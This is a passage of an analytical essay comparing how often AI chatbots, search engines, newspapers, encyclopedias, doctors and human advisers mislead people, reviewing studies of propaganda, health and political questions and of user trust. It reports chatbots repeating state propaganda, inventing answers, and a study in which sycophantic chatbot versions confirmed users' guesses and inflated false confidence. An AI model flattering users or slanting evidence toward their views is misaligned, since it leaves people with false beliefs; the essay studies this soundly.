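One recent test meets several of these conditions. In July 2026 the American public broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions to four search engines and six chatbots with web access. The questions covered 15 false narratives that China, Iran and Russia had spread since December 2025. For each narrative, the researchers wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the falsehood was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. NPR explains the method in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*.

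A chatbot's answer counted as a debunk if it challenged the falsehood at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. It was a complete failure if it did none of these and muddled if it did only some. A search failed only if every relevant link on the first page of results repeated the falsehood uncritically.

*AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports failures in 12 of 180 chatbot answers (6.7 percent) and 18 of 120 search pages (15 percent). The chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time, which leaves roughly 33 muddled answers. A stricter rule that counted those as failures would raise the chatbot failure rate to about 25 percent.

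| Scoring rule | Chatbots fail | Search fails |
|---|---|---|
| A source fails only if nothing in it challenges or avoids the falsehood | 6.7% | 15% |
| Muddled answers fail too, but search pages keep the lenient rule | about 25% | 15% |
| Muddled answers fail, and so does any page with a relevant link that repeats the falsehood | about 25% | 15% plus all mixed pages |

Search does better under the middle rule, but that rule is unfair because it grades chatbots more strictly than search. Under the last rule, search would need 30 failures in 120 to match the chatbots' 25 percent. It already has 18, so it would do worse than the chatbots if more than 12 of the other 102 pages were mixed. That seems likely. In Aslett and colleagues' study of false news articles, 38 percent of people who looked one up saw at least one unreliable news site, although such a site doesn't necessarily repeat the falsehood.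 So the chatbots would probably keep their lead if a stricter rule applied to both.

The original rule was also more lenient toward search than it looks. Background articles counted as relevant, so a page could pass with a link about the monastery's history and no correction. A page could also pass with a correct link near the bottom, which many users would never open. Chatbots got some of the same leniency. NPR describes an answer in which Meta AI presented a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France as a magazine's reporting. The answer didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that Meta AI had found no official confirmation, so anyone who stopped reading before then would have been misinformed.

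The sample is small. If the 300 results were independent, the gap between 6.7 and 15 percent would be statistically significant, but they cover only 15 narratives, and if one tool fails on a narrative, another is more likely to fail on it too. The 15 percent figure also weights Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Russia's Yandex equally, which doesn't reflect how Americans search. If Yandex accounted for 12 of the 18 failures, the other three engines together would have failed at the same rate as the chatbots.

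AI summaries on the search pages did worse than the links. They debunked most of the narratives but left the falsehood unchallenged more often. This comparison is weaker than the one with chatbots, because the researchers collected only 62 summaries and compared them with all 120 pages of links. Google produced summaries for 27 of the 30 questions and debunked most of the narratives. Bing produced summaries for fewer than half of the questions and mostly failed to debunk the narratives. More than half of the summaries therefore came from Bing and DuckDuckGo, so the average is a poor guide to what a Google user would have seen. Comparing each summary with the links underneath it would be fairer.

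Google objected that the questions were "rare" and did not represent normal use. This is a valid criticism of the percentages, which don't show which source is wrong more often overall. Suppose one question in a thousand concerns state propaganda, and the chatbot and the search engine are each wrong on a tenth of the rest. Out of 100,000 questions, the chatbot would make about 7 errors on propaganda and the search engine about 15, each on top of nearly 10,000 other errors. The chatbot still did better on the questions tested, and rare questions can matter if a foreign government has planted the answers.

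Google also said that many of the "failed" responses provided useful context and links. This is a fair objection to the scoring. A page of links passed if it had one good link, so a summary that cited a good link arguably deserved to pass too. But the Pew study found that people hardly ever click on the sources in a summary.

Repeating the test with the same questions wouldn't help much. Bing no longer produces summaries for the failed queries that NPR shared with Microsoft, and Google said that some responses had already changed. A later test could show an improvement on these 30 questions that doesn't extend to the next propaganda campaign. Researchers can avoid this by keeping some questions secret.

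The narratives may also have been easier than average to debunk, because NewsGuard had already checked all 15. Abu-Fadel reports that in related research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others, models rejected 93 percent of false narratives that a certified fact-checker had addressed and 76 percent of those that no certified fact-checker had addressed. Assistants that search the web seem to be affected by the same data voids as people who search it themselves.

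NewsGuard's other audits give higher figures. Lin and Blachez asked similar neutral and leading questions in English and found that chatbots repeated false claims 24 percent of the time. They tested 11 chatbots instead of six and used only pro-China claims, half of them about Taiwan. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the rate in its general audits of leading chatbots was 35 percent in August 2025, up from 18 percent a year earlier. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a rate above 28 percent in January 2026. The false claims differ from audit to audit, so some of these changes may reflect harder or easier claims. None of these audits tested search engines on the same claims, so they don't show whether a user would have been better off searching.

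### Search engines and language models on health questions

*Evaluating Search Engines and Large Language Models for Answering Health Questions* (Fernández-Pichel, Pichel and Losada, 2024) is the closest match for questions like Dana's. It tested four search engines and seven language models on 150 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a treatment helps with a disease, with the right answers taken from medical consensus. For search, the researchers took the top 20 results and used a language model to extract whether each page answered yes, no or neither.

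The search results were correct 50 to 70 percent of the time and the language models about 80 percent. Most of the search failures were pages that didn't answer the question. Of the pages that did answer it, 80 to 90 percent were right. Accuracy among the answers given is what matters for false beliefs, and by that measure search was about as reliable as the models, perhaps slightly more so. The models' main advantage was that they nearly always gave an answer.

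Fernández-Pichel and colleagues also simulated two kinds of reader. A "lazy" reader accepts the first clear answer, and a "diligent" one collects three answers and goes with the majority. The lazy reader opened about two pages, while the diligent one opened about five and did no better. Simulating readers this way is useful for scoring a list of links because the readers skip pages without answers, as a real person would. They still generally made fewer correct decisions than the models.

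The models' results depended on the questions and the wording. GPT-4 scored as low as 68 percent on one of the three sets of questions, even with a prompt that steered it towards reputable sources. These models are now old, and current assistants can also search the web, so current assistants probably have a lower error rate on such questions. The rate may not be lower for every question, because the models' accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers gave them three passages from Google that were all wrong.

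The search engines also did badly on the questions that every model got wrong. In the COVID-19 set, the share of correct pages among the top ten results fell from 53 percent on all questions to 6 percent on these questions. In the other two sets it fell from 50 to 23 percent and from 60 to 4 percent. If this is typical, many people whom an assistant misinforms would have found the same wrong answer, or none, through a search engine. But every model failed on only 2 to 6 percent of each set, or one to three questions out of 50, so this is weak evidence for a general rule.

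Agnoli and colleagues tested a much newer system on more realistic questions in September 2026, but they assessed the ordinary links only for the credibility of their sources, not for accuracy. The top five links scored slightly higher than the overviews' sources on four of six measures, such as having an identifiable medical author or publisher. The differences were at most a fifth of a standard deviation.

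Even within this study, error rates differed widely between the physicians' checklists. On a general check, 93 percent of the overviews contained no factually incorrect information. On the specific check, 22 percent made at least one claim that physicians had warned against, such as advice to monitor a drug every two weeks when it could become toxic within days. Overviews earned 54 percent of the available points for accuracy, with 89 percent of the lost points due to omissions, and only 22 percent for completeness. Five full medical pages would surely cover more of the checklist than a summary of under 300 words, but they might also contain more of the harmful claims. Testing this would require grading those pages with the same checklists.

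### Newspapers, encyclopedias and doctors

Older sources have published error rates too, and some are surprisingly high. For *Accuracy Matters* (2005), the journalism researcher Scott Maier surveyed 4,800 people whom 14 American newspapers had cited as sources, and they found errors in 61 percent of the local news and feature stories. They could report anything from a misspelled name to a misleading emphasis, so the figure doesn't mean that 61 percent of stories would give readers a false belief about something important. It may also miss some errors, because the people surveyed couldn't catch mistakes in parts of a story they knew nothing about.

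The journal *Nature* ran a better matched comparison of encyclopedias, described in *Internet encyclopaedias go head to head* (Giles, 2005). Experts reviewed 42 pairs of science articles from Wikipedia and Encyclopaedia Britannica without knowing which was which. They found four serious errors in each encyclopedia. They also found 162 smaller errors, omissions or misleading statements in Wikipedia (about four per article) and 123 in Britannica (about three per article). Britannica disputed the method, partly because the reviewers had counted omissions. Still, the same experts judged both encyclopedias on the same topics by the same rules, which most tests of assistants don't do. Someone could repeat the comparison today with an assistant's articles as a third set.

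Doctors' measured error rate depends on how researchers look for mistakes. In *The frequency of diagnostic errors in outpatient care* (2014), Singh, Meyer and Thomas combined studies of medical records and estimated that about 5 percent of American adults experience a diagnostic error in outpatient care each year. They counted an error only if the doctor had missed an opportunity to make the right diagnosis with the evidence available. In *Comparison of Physician and Computer Diagnostic Accuracy* (2016), Semigran and colleagues gave doctors written descriptions of patients, and the doctors' first diagnosis was wrong 28 percent of the time. Most real cases are probably easier to diagnose, and a doctor can examine the patient or order a test.

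The earlier calculation was based on the assumption that professionals are wrong on 5 percent of questions. The outpatient estimate is also 5 percent, but it doesn't confirm that assumption because it measures the share of patients with a missed diagnosis, not the share of questions answered wrongly. A pharmacist's error rate on drug interactions could be quite different from both.

### The broadcasters' study

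In October 2025, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, published a study of how AI assistants handle news. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity common news questions and graded the answers. The criteria, listed in the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, included accuracy, sourcing, context and separating opinion from fact. The journalists found a significant issue in 45 percent of answers. MediaPost's *AI Assistants Provide Answers Full Of Errors, Study Says* reports serious sourcing problems in 31 percent and major accuracy problems in 20 percent.

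The 20 percent of answers with accuracy problems is more relevant to false beliefs about the news than the 45 percent with any significant issue. An answer that attributes a true fact to the wrong newspaper misleads people only about who reported it. Gemini had significant issues in 76 percent of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing, so ranking the assistants by accuracy alone could give quite different results.

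The study can't show whether assistants are worse than the news, because no journalist wrote answers to the same questions for the graders to mark. Comparing its results with Maier's figure for newspapers tells us little, because a newspaper story is usually longer than a chatbot's answer and so has more room for mistakes, and the people quoted in a story notice different things from a journalist with a marking sheet. The result also depends on which issues are counted. Newspapers, at 61 percent, did worse than assistants at 45, but Maier's sources could report any error, while the broadcasters' 45 percent includes only significant issues. Search Engine Journal's *AI Assistants Show Significant Issues In 45% Of News Answers* puts the share of answers with an issue of any size at 81 percent, which would make the newspapers look better.

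The broadcasters could add the missing comparison with fairly little effort. They could ask some of their own reporters to answer the same questions in a few minutes each, then mix those answers with the assistants' without telling the graders who wrote which. The graders shouldn't know because they work for organisations that compete with assistants for readers. Reporters would no doubt make mistakes too, and the comparison would show how many.

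The study's one usable comparison is with an earlier BBC study, which used the same method in February 2025 and found significant issues in more than half of the answers it checked, according to DW. The later figure of 45 percent suggests some improvement, although the second study covered many more countries and languages. Both studies are old for this field, and the later one tested the free versions of the assistants.

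### Which figures can be compared

| Figures | Comparable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots 6.7%, search pages 15% on state propaganda | Yes, on those questions | Same questions and a similarly lenient rule |
| AI summaries and search links in the same test | Only roughly | 62 summaries against 120 pages |
| Older language models about 20% wrong, search answers 10–20% wrong on health | Yes, for those models | Same questions, with non-answers set aside for search |
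| AI Overviews 22%, doctors 5% | No | Harmful claims in answers against patients with a missed diagnosis |
| Assistants 45%, newspapers 61% | No | Different judges, units and thresholds |
| Wikipedia 162 errors, Britannica 123 | Yes | Same topics and blind reviewers |
| AI Overviews 11% unsupported, any rate for search links | No | Lack of support is not falsehood, and links have no citations to check |

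None of the comparable pairs matches a current assistant with a professional or a newspaper. The evidence suggests that assistants are about as accurate as search or better, but the advantage is smaller and less certain than the invented rates of 10 and 25 percent implied.

If people accept 80 percent of an assistant's errors, as in the invented example, and 40 percent of a search engine's, the assistant produces fewer false beliefs only if its error rate is less than half the search engine's. Even the favourable result on propaganda, where chatbots failed in 12 of 180 answers, only just meets that condition, and two more failures would have been enough to miss it.

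## Comparisons with unaided people, human advisers and other chatbots

The 80 percent acceptance rate in that calculation is invented, but Shaw and Nave (2026) measured almost exactly the same rate in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They ran three experiments with 1,372 people in total. The first, a laboratory experiment with 359 people, compared users of an assistant with people who had no help.

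Participants worked on seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10. In the experiment, 121 people worked alone, and 238 had a chat window with OpenAI's GPT-4o that they could use or ignore. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation each time.

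People used the chat on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they adopted 92.7 percent of its right answers and 79.8 percent of its wrong ones. These rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.62 and a response bias (c) of about −1.14, so people were somewhat able to tell right answers from wrong ones but adopted most of both.

People working alone answered 45.8 percent of the puzzles correctly. People with access to a chatbot answered 71.0 percent correctly when the chatbot was right and 31.5 percent when it was wrong. These last two figures include puzzles on which people never opened the chat.

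### How much harm the wrong answers did

The 80 percent rate at which people adopted the chatbot's wrong answers overstates its harm, because those were the wrong answers people tend to give anyway. People working alone got 54 percent of the puzzles wrong. With a wrong chatbot available, they got 68.5 percent wrong, an increase of 14.3 points. If the chat window made no difference to people who left it closed, the chatbot's wrong answers led to about 27 fewer right answers per 100 consultations (14.3 ÷ 0.528). People adopted about 80 wrong answers per 100 consultations, so in about two thirds of those cases they would have been wrong without the chatbot.

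Shaw and Nave call the behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Some participants surely did this, but the experiment didn't record what people thought before they opened the chat. Someone who reached 10 cents on their own and then saw the chatbot agree counts the same as someone who copied the answer without reading the question.

The figures also show how accurate the chatbot had to be to do more good than harm. A right answer from it raised accuracy by 25.2 points and a wrong one lowered it by 14.3. If a is the share of its answers that are right, gains equal losses when:

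a × 25.2 = (1 − a) × 14.3

This puts the break-even point, a, at about 36 percent, or 37.5 percent using the abstract's rounded figures of 25 and 15. The chatbot was right about half the time, so it raised people's average accuracy from 46 to 51 percent. If people had copied every answer they asked for, the break-even point would have been their own accuracy of 46 percent. It was lower because they rejected some of the wrong answers.

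This calculation assumes that people would treat each answer the same way however often the chatbot was right, which is doubtful if they become less careful as errors become rarer. It also gives equal weight to a right answer gained and a right answer lost. The break-even point would be higher on easier puzzles, because people would get more of them right unaided and so have fewer right answers to gain from the chatbot and more to lose.

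The second experiment gave some people only 30 seconds per puzzle. The third paid some people for right answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right.

| Condition | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 93% | 80% | 0.62 | −1.14 |
| Experiment 2, no time limit | 80% | 75% | 0.19 | −0.76 |
| Experiment 2, 30 seconds | 67% | 72% | −0.14 | −0.52 |
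| Experiment 3, no payment or feedback | 88% | 80% | 0.31 | −1.00 |
| Experiment 3, payment and feedback | 92% | 58% | 1.22 | −0.81 |

Payment and feedback together roughly quadrupled d′, so the low discernment in the other conditions was partly due to a lack of effort or information. The experiment can't show whether payment or feedback mattered, because the same people got both.

The people who became better at judging the chatbot also needed it less, because payment and feedback raised their accuracy without it from 42 to 64 percent. The chatbot accuracy needed to break even rose from about 31 to 53 percent. A chatbot that was right half the time therefore raised the accuracy of unpaid people by about 7 points and lowered that of paid people by about 1 point. These estimates are rough because each person solved only one puzzle without the chatbot.

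The effect on confidence also looks different when compared with the unaided group. In the first experiment, people with the chatbot were 77 percent confident on average, and people working alone were 65 percent confident. Some of that increase was justified, because the chatbot users were also about 5 points more accurate. But the gap between confidence and accuracy was 26 points with the chatbot and about 20 without it.

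An unaided control group can show whether a chatbot of known accuracy leaves people better or worse off than thinking for themselves. It can't show that people defer to chatbots more than to other sources, because they might have copied just as many wrong answers from a friend who was good at maths or from a printed answer key with misprints. An unaided group is also a better baseline for puzzles than for Dana's question, because nobody can work out what grapefruit does to simvastatin by reasoning alone.

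Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, used an unaided control group to look for harm that remains after people stop using an AI assistant. In randomised trials, 1,222 people worked on tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension, some of them with an assistant. After about ten minutes, the researchers removed the assistant. The people who had used it then did worse and gave up more often than those who had never had it. This is evidence of a harm that counting false beliefs would miss, though a human tutor who did all the work and then left might have had the same effect.

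### Questions on which the assistant was almost always wrong

People who answer a hard question without help can say that they don't know. Shaw and Nave didn't measure how often people did this, but it was the main outcome in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026).

In five experiments, researchers asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian cartoon. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers picked details mostly missing from text on the internet so that the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, would invent answers, and it was wrong almost every time.

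In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 percent of the questions, while people who could ask the AI declined 6 percent. In the second and later experiments, everyone who asked the AI got a saved wrong answer from the model. The table gives the results of two of these experiments for people with no money at stake. The last column is 100 minus the other two.

| | Declined | Right | Wrong |
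|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no AI | 17% | 28% | 55% |
| Study 2, AI on request | 1% | 10% | 89% |
| Study 4, no AI | 35% | 27% | 38% |
| Study 4, AI answer shown automatically | 1% | 7% | 92% |

In study 2, of the 34 extra wrong answers per 100 questions, about 16 replaced an "I don't know" and about 18 replaced a right answer. When no money was at stake, the share of right answers across the experiments fell from 27.5 to 9.2 percent. So the AI not only filled gaps in people's knowledge with wrong answers but also led people away from right answers that they knew or could have guessed.

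Counting wrong answers understates the change in belief, because someone who says "green" with 30 percent confidence hardly has a false belief about the turtle. The researchers counted hedged guesses such as "green?" as answers, and many of the unaided answers were probably guesses like this. In study 2, the only one that measured confidence, people without AI rated their confidence in their answers at an average of 29.6 out of 100, compared with 75.9 for people with AI.

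Financial incentives helped a little. In study 3, some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. With these incentives, participants with AI declined 8 percent of the questions instead of 2 percent, and got 16 percent right instead of 11 percent. They would still have lost about 36 cents each over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for people without AI.

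The design separates having an answer from having a good answer. With an ordinary assistant, fewer people saying "I don't know" could mean that more people know. That can't be the explanation here, because the researchers chose questions the AI would get wrong. The paper also argues that the result can't reflect sensible delegation to a reliable tool. The AI was indeed unreliable on these questions, but participants had no way of knowing that, so their decision to trust it may still have been sensible. Three leading models the researchers also tested often got most of the questions right, and the hardest question was the only one all three failed, so someone whose own assistant usually answers film questions correctly had a fair reason to believe this one.

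It is also unclear whether the effect depended on the source being an AI. None of the five experiments had a group that could use a search engine, ask another person or look in a film guide with mistakes in it. Almost any source that supplies an answer will reduce the number of people who say they don't have one. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that the danger is greater with AI than with search because a search might turn up conflicting sources, but they didn't test this.

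The film study also contrasts its participants with people in advice-taking studies, who discount advice. But those people had to give their own estimate first and the film participants didn't, so the contrast may come from the procedure rather than the adviser.

### Human advisers

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* comes closest to a fair comparison between AI and human advisers. In its fourth experiment, people answered two-choice questions, mostly about science and probability, such as whether a billiard ball or the Earth shrunk to the same size would be smoother. They then discussed five of the questions by text message with an adviser, answered again, and learned the right answer after each conversation.

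People ended up with the adviser's answer 83 percent of the time when the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-5 and 65 percent of the time when it was human, but these figures include conversations in which the adviser argued for the answer the person had already given. When the adviser disagreed with the person in the first conversation, people switched to the AI's answer 83 percent of the time and to the human's 50 percent of the time. In the last conversation, in which the adviser always disagreed, the figures were about 71 percent for the AI and about 48 percent for humans.

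The human advisers were other participants, not experts. They were recruited online in the same way, and the researchers randomly assigned them a side to argue. On 48 percent of the questions, they had to argue against their own answer. They knew about as much as the people they were advising, and typed messages about a quarter as long as the AI's. Even when arguing for a right answer, they made false statements in 35 percent of conversations, compared with about 5 percent for the AI; one human adviser claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall.

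The last conversations show how often people accepted right and wrong answers from each kind of adviser:

| Adviser | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78% | 63% | 0.44 | −0.55 |
| Human stranger | 65% | 33% | 0.83 | +0.03 |
| Stranger arguing against own first answer | 74% | 26% | 1.29 | 0.00 |
| Stranger arguing for own first answer | 56% | 43% | 0.33 | +0.01 |

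The first two rows suggest that people were more credulous towards the AI than towards human advisers and worse at catching its errors. They accepted 63 percent of wrong answers from the AI and 33 percent from human advisers, a large difference. The evidence for a difference in discernment is weaker, because the study's test of whether truth mattered more for human advisers than for the AI was not significant.

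The last two rows suggest another explanation for the difference in discernment. People easily recognized a wrong answer when a stranger had to defend it without believing it. When strangers defended a wrong answer they had chosen themselves, people accepted the answer 43 percent of the time and showed no better discernment than with the AI. A mistaken friend or pharmacist is like the second group of strangers, since they also believe what they say. Each row is based on only about 60 conversations, so the percentages could easily be off by 10 points or more. Still, 43 percent is probably a better baseline for honest human error than 33 percent, and using it reduces the AI's lead from 30 points to 20.

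We can't infer from either figure how readily people believe a pharmacist who is wrong, because a pharmacist has training, a white coat and a legal duty to get it right. The experiment gives a rough value for friends and relatives, who had no direct figure in the earlier table of older sources, but a friend also has a history with the person asking. The participants were also about 90 percent sure of their first answers on average. Dana had no first answer, so she would presumably accept more of what either kind of adviser said.

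An assistant that is more persuasive than a stranger makes people more credulous only to the extent that it replaces people like that stranger. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026) cites a survey that gives some idea of how often this happens with money questions. Among American adults who had looked for financial guidance in the previous year, 73 percent had done internet research, 35 percent had asked family, 32 percent a professional and 23 percent friends, while 18 percent had used AI tools. These are shares of people, not of questions, but they suggest that neither friends nor professionals are the main source that a financial chatbot replaces.

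### The argument and the label

The AI might have won because its arguments were better or because people trust AI. Participants weren't told what kind of adviser they had. Of those who talked to the AI, 94 percent guessed correctly that it was an AI. Those who talked to a human did no better than chance, with 53 percent guessing AI. Human advisers won about as often whichever way the participant guessed, with rates of 51 and 47 percent. If people had simply deferred to anything they took for an AI, the humans they mistook for one should have done much better.

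The study's third experiment offers another way to separate the two. An AI recommended the wrong answer to the question that each of 420 students was most sure of having answered correctly. Their confidence in these answers averaged 95 percent. Some students discussed the question with the AI, while others saw only a line, labelled as coming from an "LLM Assistant", that named the answer without giving reasons. Of the students who discussed the question, 42 percent changed their answers, compared with 17 percent of those who saw only the line. By the study's estimate, about 3 percent would have switched by chance.

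A bare recommendation with an AI label had some effect, and conversation more than doubled it. The 25-point difference can't be attributed to argument alone, because the labels also differed. The instructions attributed the hint to "an experimental AI assistant", which may have put people off, while the conversation was with "an advisor". No group saw the same hint with no label or with another student's name on it, so we can't tell how much of the 17 percent was due to the AI label.

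Argument also helped people recognise the truth. In the earlier conversations of the same experiment, students who got no feedback accepted 81 percent of the AI's right answers and 48 percent of its wrong ones when they disagreed with it at first. For bare hints, the figures were 25 and 32 percent. Conversation therefore raised acceptance of wrong answers by 16 points, but it also made students better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with d′ rising from about −0.2 to 0.9. Unlike a bare answer, an explanation gives people something to check. This comparison wasn't part of the study's planned analysis, and right answers had a much smaller advantage over wrong ones when people were unsure of their own answers.

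To measure the effect of a source label, researchers can keep the message the same and change only the label. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, did this with 285 American adults. For each of eight money problems, they prepared advice in a neutral, analytical AI style, a certified planner's style and the chatty style of an online forum, keeping the facts, figures and recommendation the same. Participants saw correct labels, no labels or swapped labels.

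Participants preferred the planner's style to the AI style on nine of ten ratings, by 0.20 to 0.47 standard deviations. Without any labels they still preferred it on eight, and correct labels added little. The clearest label effect came from falsely putting an expert's name on the AI-style text, which raised its ratings for overall quality and for fitting the person's situation by 0.47 standard deviations each, compared with no name. In their companion paper, which uses the same 285 people and so isn't a replication, Kapadia and colleagues report that style mattered more broadly than labels, and that an expert label mainly made the source seem more knowledgeable.

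These results give little support to the idea that people believe an answer because a machine gave it. If anything, the AI's text did better when it was labelled as a human expert's. But participants only rated advice and said whether they would follow it. The advice was also sound, so the experiment can't provide a value for f or show whether a label affects discernment.

*Label Over Logic?* (2026) has a design that could test discernment. It showed 505 people identical news comments, some with a logical fallacy, and labelled them as written by a human, by an AI or by the two together, or gave no label. It concludes that source labels bias people's judgements of fallacies more than language models' judgements. Spotting a bad argument is a different task from spotting a false claim, since a fallacious comment can have a true conclusion. Applying the same method to true and false answers to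 health questions would show directly whether an AI label changes people's threshold, their discernment or neither.

### One chatbot against another

Another chatbot is the right baseline for a developer, who can change how an assistant behaves but not what else people might consult. Chatbots differ in how often they have been right in the past. In the fourth experiment with human advisers, GPT-5 won 90 percent of final conversations if it had been right in all four earlier ones and 55 percent if it had been right in two. For human advisers, the same difference raised the rate only from 45 to 51 percent.

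These participants learned the right answer each time. In the third experiment, some students got no feedback, and a chatbot that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 48 percent of them to give up an answer they were sure of, compared with 21 percent of students who got feedback. A developer could compare two assistants in this way and find that users accept errors equally often from both, even though one is much less reliable.

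Assistants also differ in which facts they present. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* compared five versions of a chatbot based on GPT-5.1, using a puzzle from the 1960s. Each of 557 people saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to guess the rule behind them. They made three guesses, said how confident they were in each, and got another sequence from the chatbot between guesses. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but most people start with a narrower guess, such as even numbers that go up by two.

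| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a fixed list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The fifth version, which had instructions to praise the person's thinking, led 11.8 percent of people to the rule.

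The mechanism doesn't require people to be gullible. Suppose someone is 70 percent sure that the rule is "even numbers going up by two" and 30 percent sure that it is "any even numbers". The chatbot shows her 8-10-12. Far fewer sequences fit the narrow rule, so this one might be ten times as likely under the narrow rule as under the broad one. She treats the example as independent evidence and becomes about 96 percent sure, which would be right if the chatbot had picked the sequence without regard to her guess. But it picked 8-10-12 because of her guess and would have done so under either rule, so she has learned nothing about which rule is correct and should stay at 70 percent.

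A random sequence such as 14-2-20 rules out her guess and any other guess that the numbers must rise. A sequence chosen to contradict her, such as 2-8-14, rules out "up by two" but still fits "going up". This may be why random sequences worked better. The fall in confidence was mostly appropriate, because 70 percent of the people who saw random sequences still had the wrong rule.

The comparison between the ordinary chatbot and random sequences was exploratory. More people failed to finish in the random group, where about 16 percent gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2 percent in the group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. If everyone who dropped out had failed to find the rule, the success rate with random sequences would be about 25 percent, still four times the ordinary chatbot's.

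Every sequence in the table obeyed the true rule, so the chatbot's error rate was zero. The earlier sum would count no false beliefs, even though most people finished with one. An audit that checks an assistant's statements one by one would also miss these false beliefs. If Dana tells an assistant that grapefruit juice is surely harmless, the assistant could reply with several true facts about vitamin C and leave her more certain.

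The experiment shows that an ordinary chatbot did worse than one its developer could have built, at least for this puzzle. It doesn't show that people did worse with the chatbot than they would have without one, because no group had to guess from 2-4-6 alone. It also doesn't show that people would have found less slanted evidence elsewhere. The paper cites research in which people typed searches that contained their opinion, such as "caffeine health risks", and got results that matched it.

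## Comparisons with web search and users' usual sources

Chatbot users can usually search the web instead, so several teams have compared them with people who used web search or their usual sources. Most of these comparisons found no clear difference in accuracy. That could mean chatbots and search are about equally accurate, or that the studies were too small to show which is better.

### The UK trial on political knowledge

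The UK AI Security Institute ran a randomised trial alongside its election survey. Luettgau and colleagues had 1,147 people in the UK rate 16 statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy, from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). Eight statements were true, taken from reports by think tanks with varied political leanings, and eight were false. Each person then researched two of the four topics, chosen at random, and rated the statements again. 584 people used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral), and 563 used a search engine without AI features. Each person's other two topics served as a control, because ratings can drift when people see the same statement twice.

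Ratings changed only slightly. Agreement with true statements rose by 0.13 points among chatbot users and 0.08 among search users, while agreement with false statements fell by 0.18 and 0.10 points, respectively. Chatbot users spent about 18 minutes on their research, and search users spent about 20.

The main analysis combined these changes into a single measure of how much research widened the gap between people's ratings of true and false statements. Research widened the gap by 0.26 on the statistical model's scale, which is not the same as points on the questionnaire. The gap widened by 0.02 more with a chatbot than with search (95 percent interval −0.09 to 0.13). The paper concludes that chatbots increase political knowledge "to the same extent" as search. The UK AI Security Institute's public summary, *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, says "almost exactly the same extent".

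### Equivalence testing

An ordinary significance test checks whether the data are hard to reconcile with a difference of zero. If the confidence interval contains zero, the data are consistent with no difference, but they may also be consistent with many other values. A trial with ten people in each group would usually find "no significant difference" between two tools even if one were considerably better.

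Equivalence testing puts the burden of proof on the claim that two things are equal. Before seeing the data, researchers choose a band of differences that they would consider too small to matter. The usual rule then has three outcomes:

| Where the interval falls | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Entirely inside the band | Equal for practical purposes |
| Entirely outside the band | Different by enough to matter |
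| Partly inside and partly outside | Undecided |

Luettgau and colleagues chose a band of ±0.05. Their interval extends past both ends of the band, so the result is inconclusive. However, they count the fact that the interval encloses the whole band as further support for "no difference". By that reasoning, a smaller trial would have been better evidence of equality, because its wider interval would have enclosed the band more easily.

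The paper also reports that a statistical model with separate terms for chatbots and search predicted the ratings no better than a model without them. This result has the same weakness, since a small real difference would hardly improve the predictions.

A much larger trial could settle the question, but if the true difference were exactly zero, researchers would need roughly 15,000 people for an 80 percent chance of getting an interval inside ±0.05. They could also widen the band to ±0.15, which would have contained the whole interval, but they would then have to call a difference negligible even if it were more than half the size of the benefit people got from doing the research at all.

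The trial still rules out many possible differences between chatbots and search. If the average benefit of research was 0.26, the interval runs from chatbot users gaining about 30 percent less than search users to gaining about two thirds more. At either end, chatbot users finished better informed than they started. This is good evidence that chatbots of this kind don't leave people more misinformed about politics than before they asked, but weaker evidence that people lose nothing by switching from search.

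In separate trials with 1,711 people, the researchers instructed GPT-4o to agree with the user's existing views or to argue for a randomly chosen side. Knowledge gained differed from that with ordinary GPT-4o by 0.03, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.12. Under the paper's band, this result is also undecided, as are the comparisons of chatbots with search on trust in institutions, political opinions and extremism.

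People rated only statements that the researchers had chosen, so a user could believe a crime statistic that a chatbot had invented, and if it wasn't on the list, the result wouldn't change. The trial therefore shows how well chatbots and search corrected a particular set of falsehoods, but not how often users accepted wrong answers from either.

Luettgau and colleagues list other limits: one country, one election cycle, four issues, short sessions and a small sample of models that left out those known for strong political bias. Unlike newer chatbots, the ones tested could not search the web, and the control group's search engine lacked the AI summaries that most people now see.

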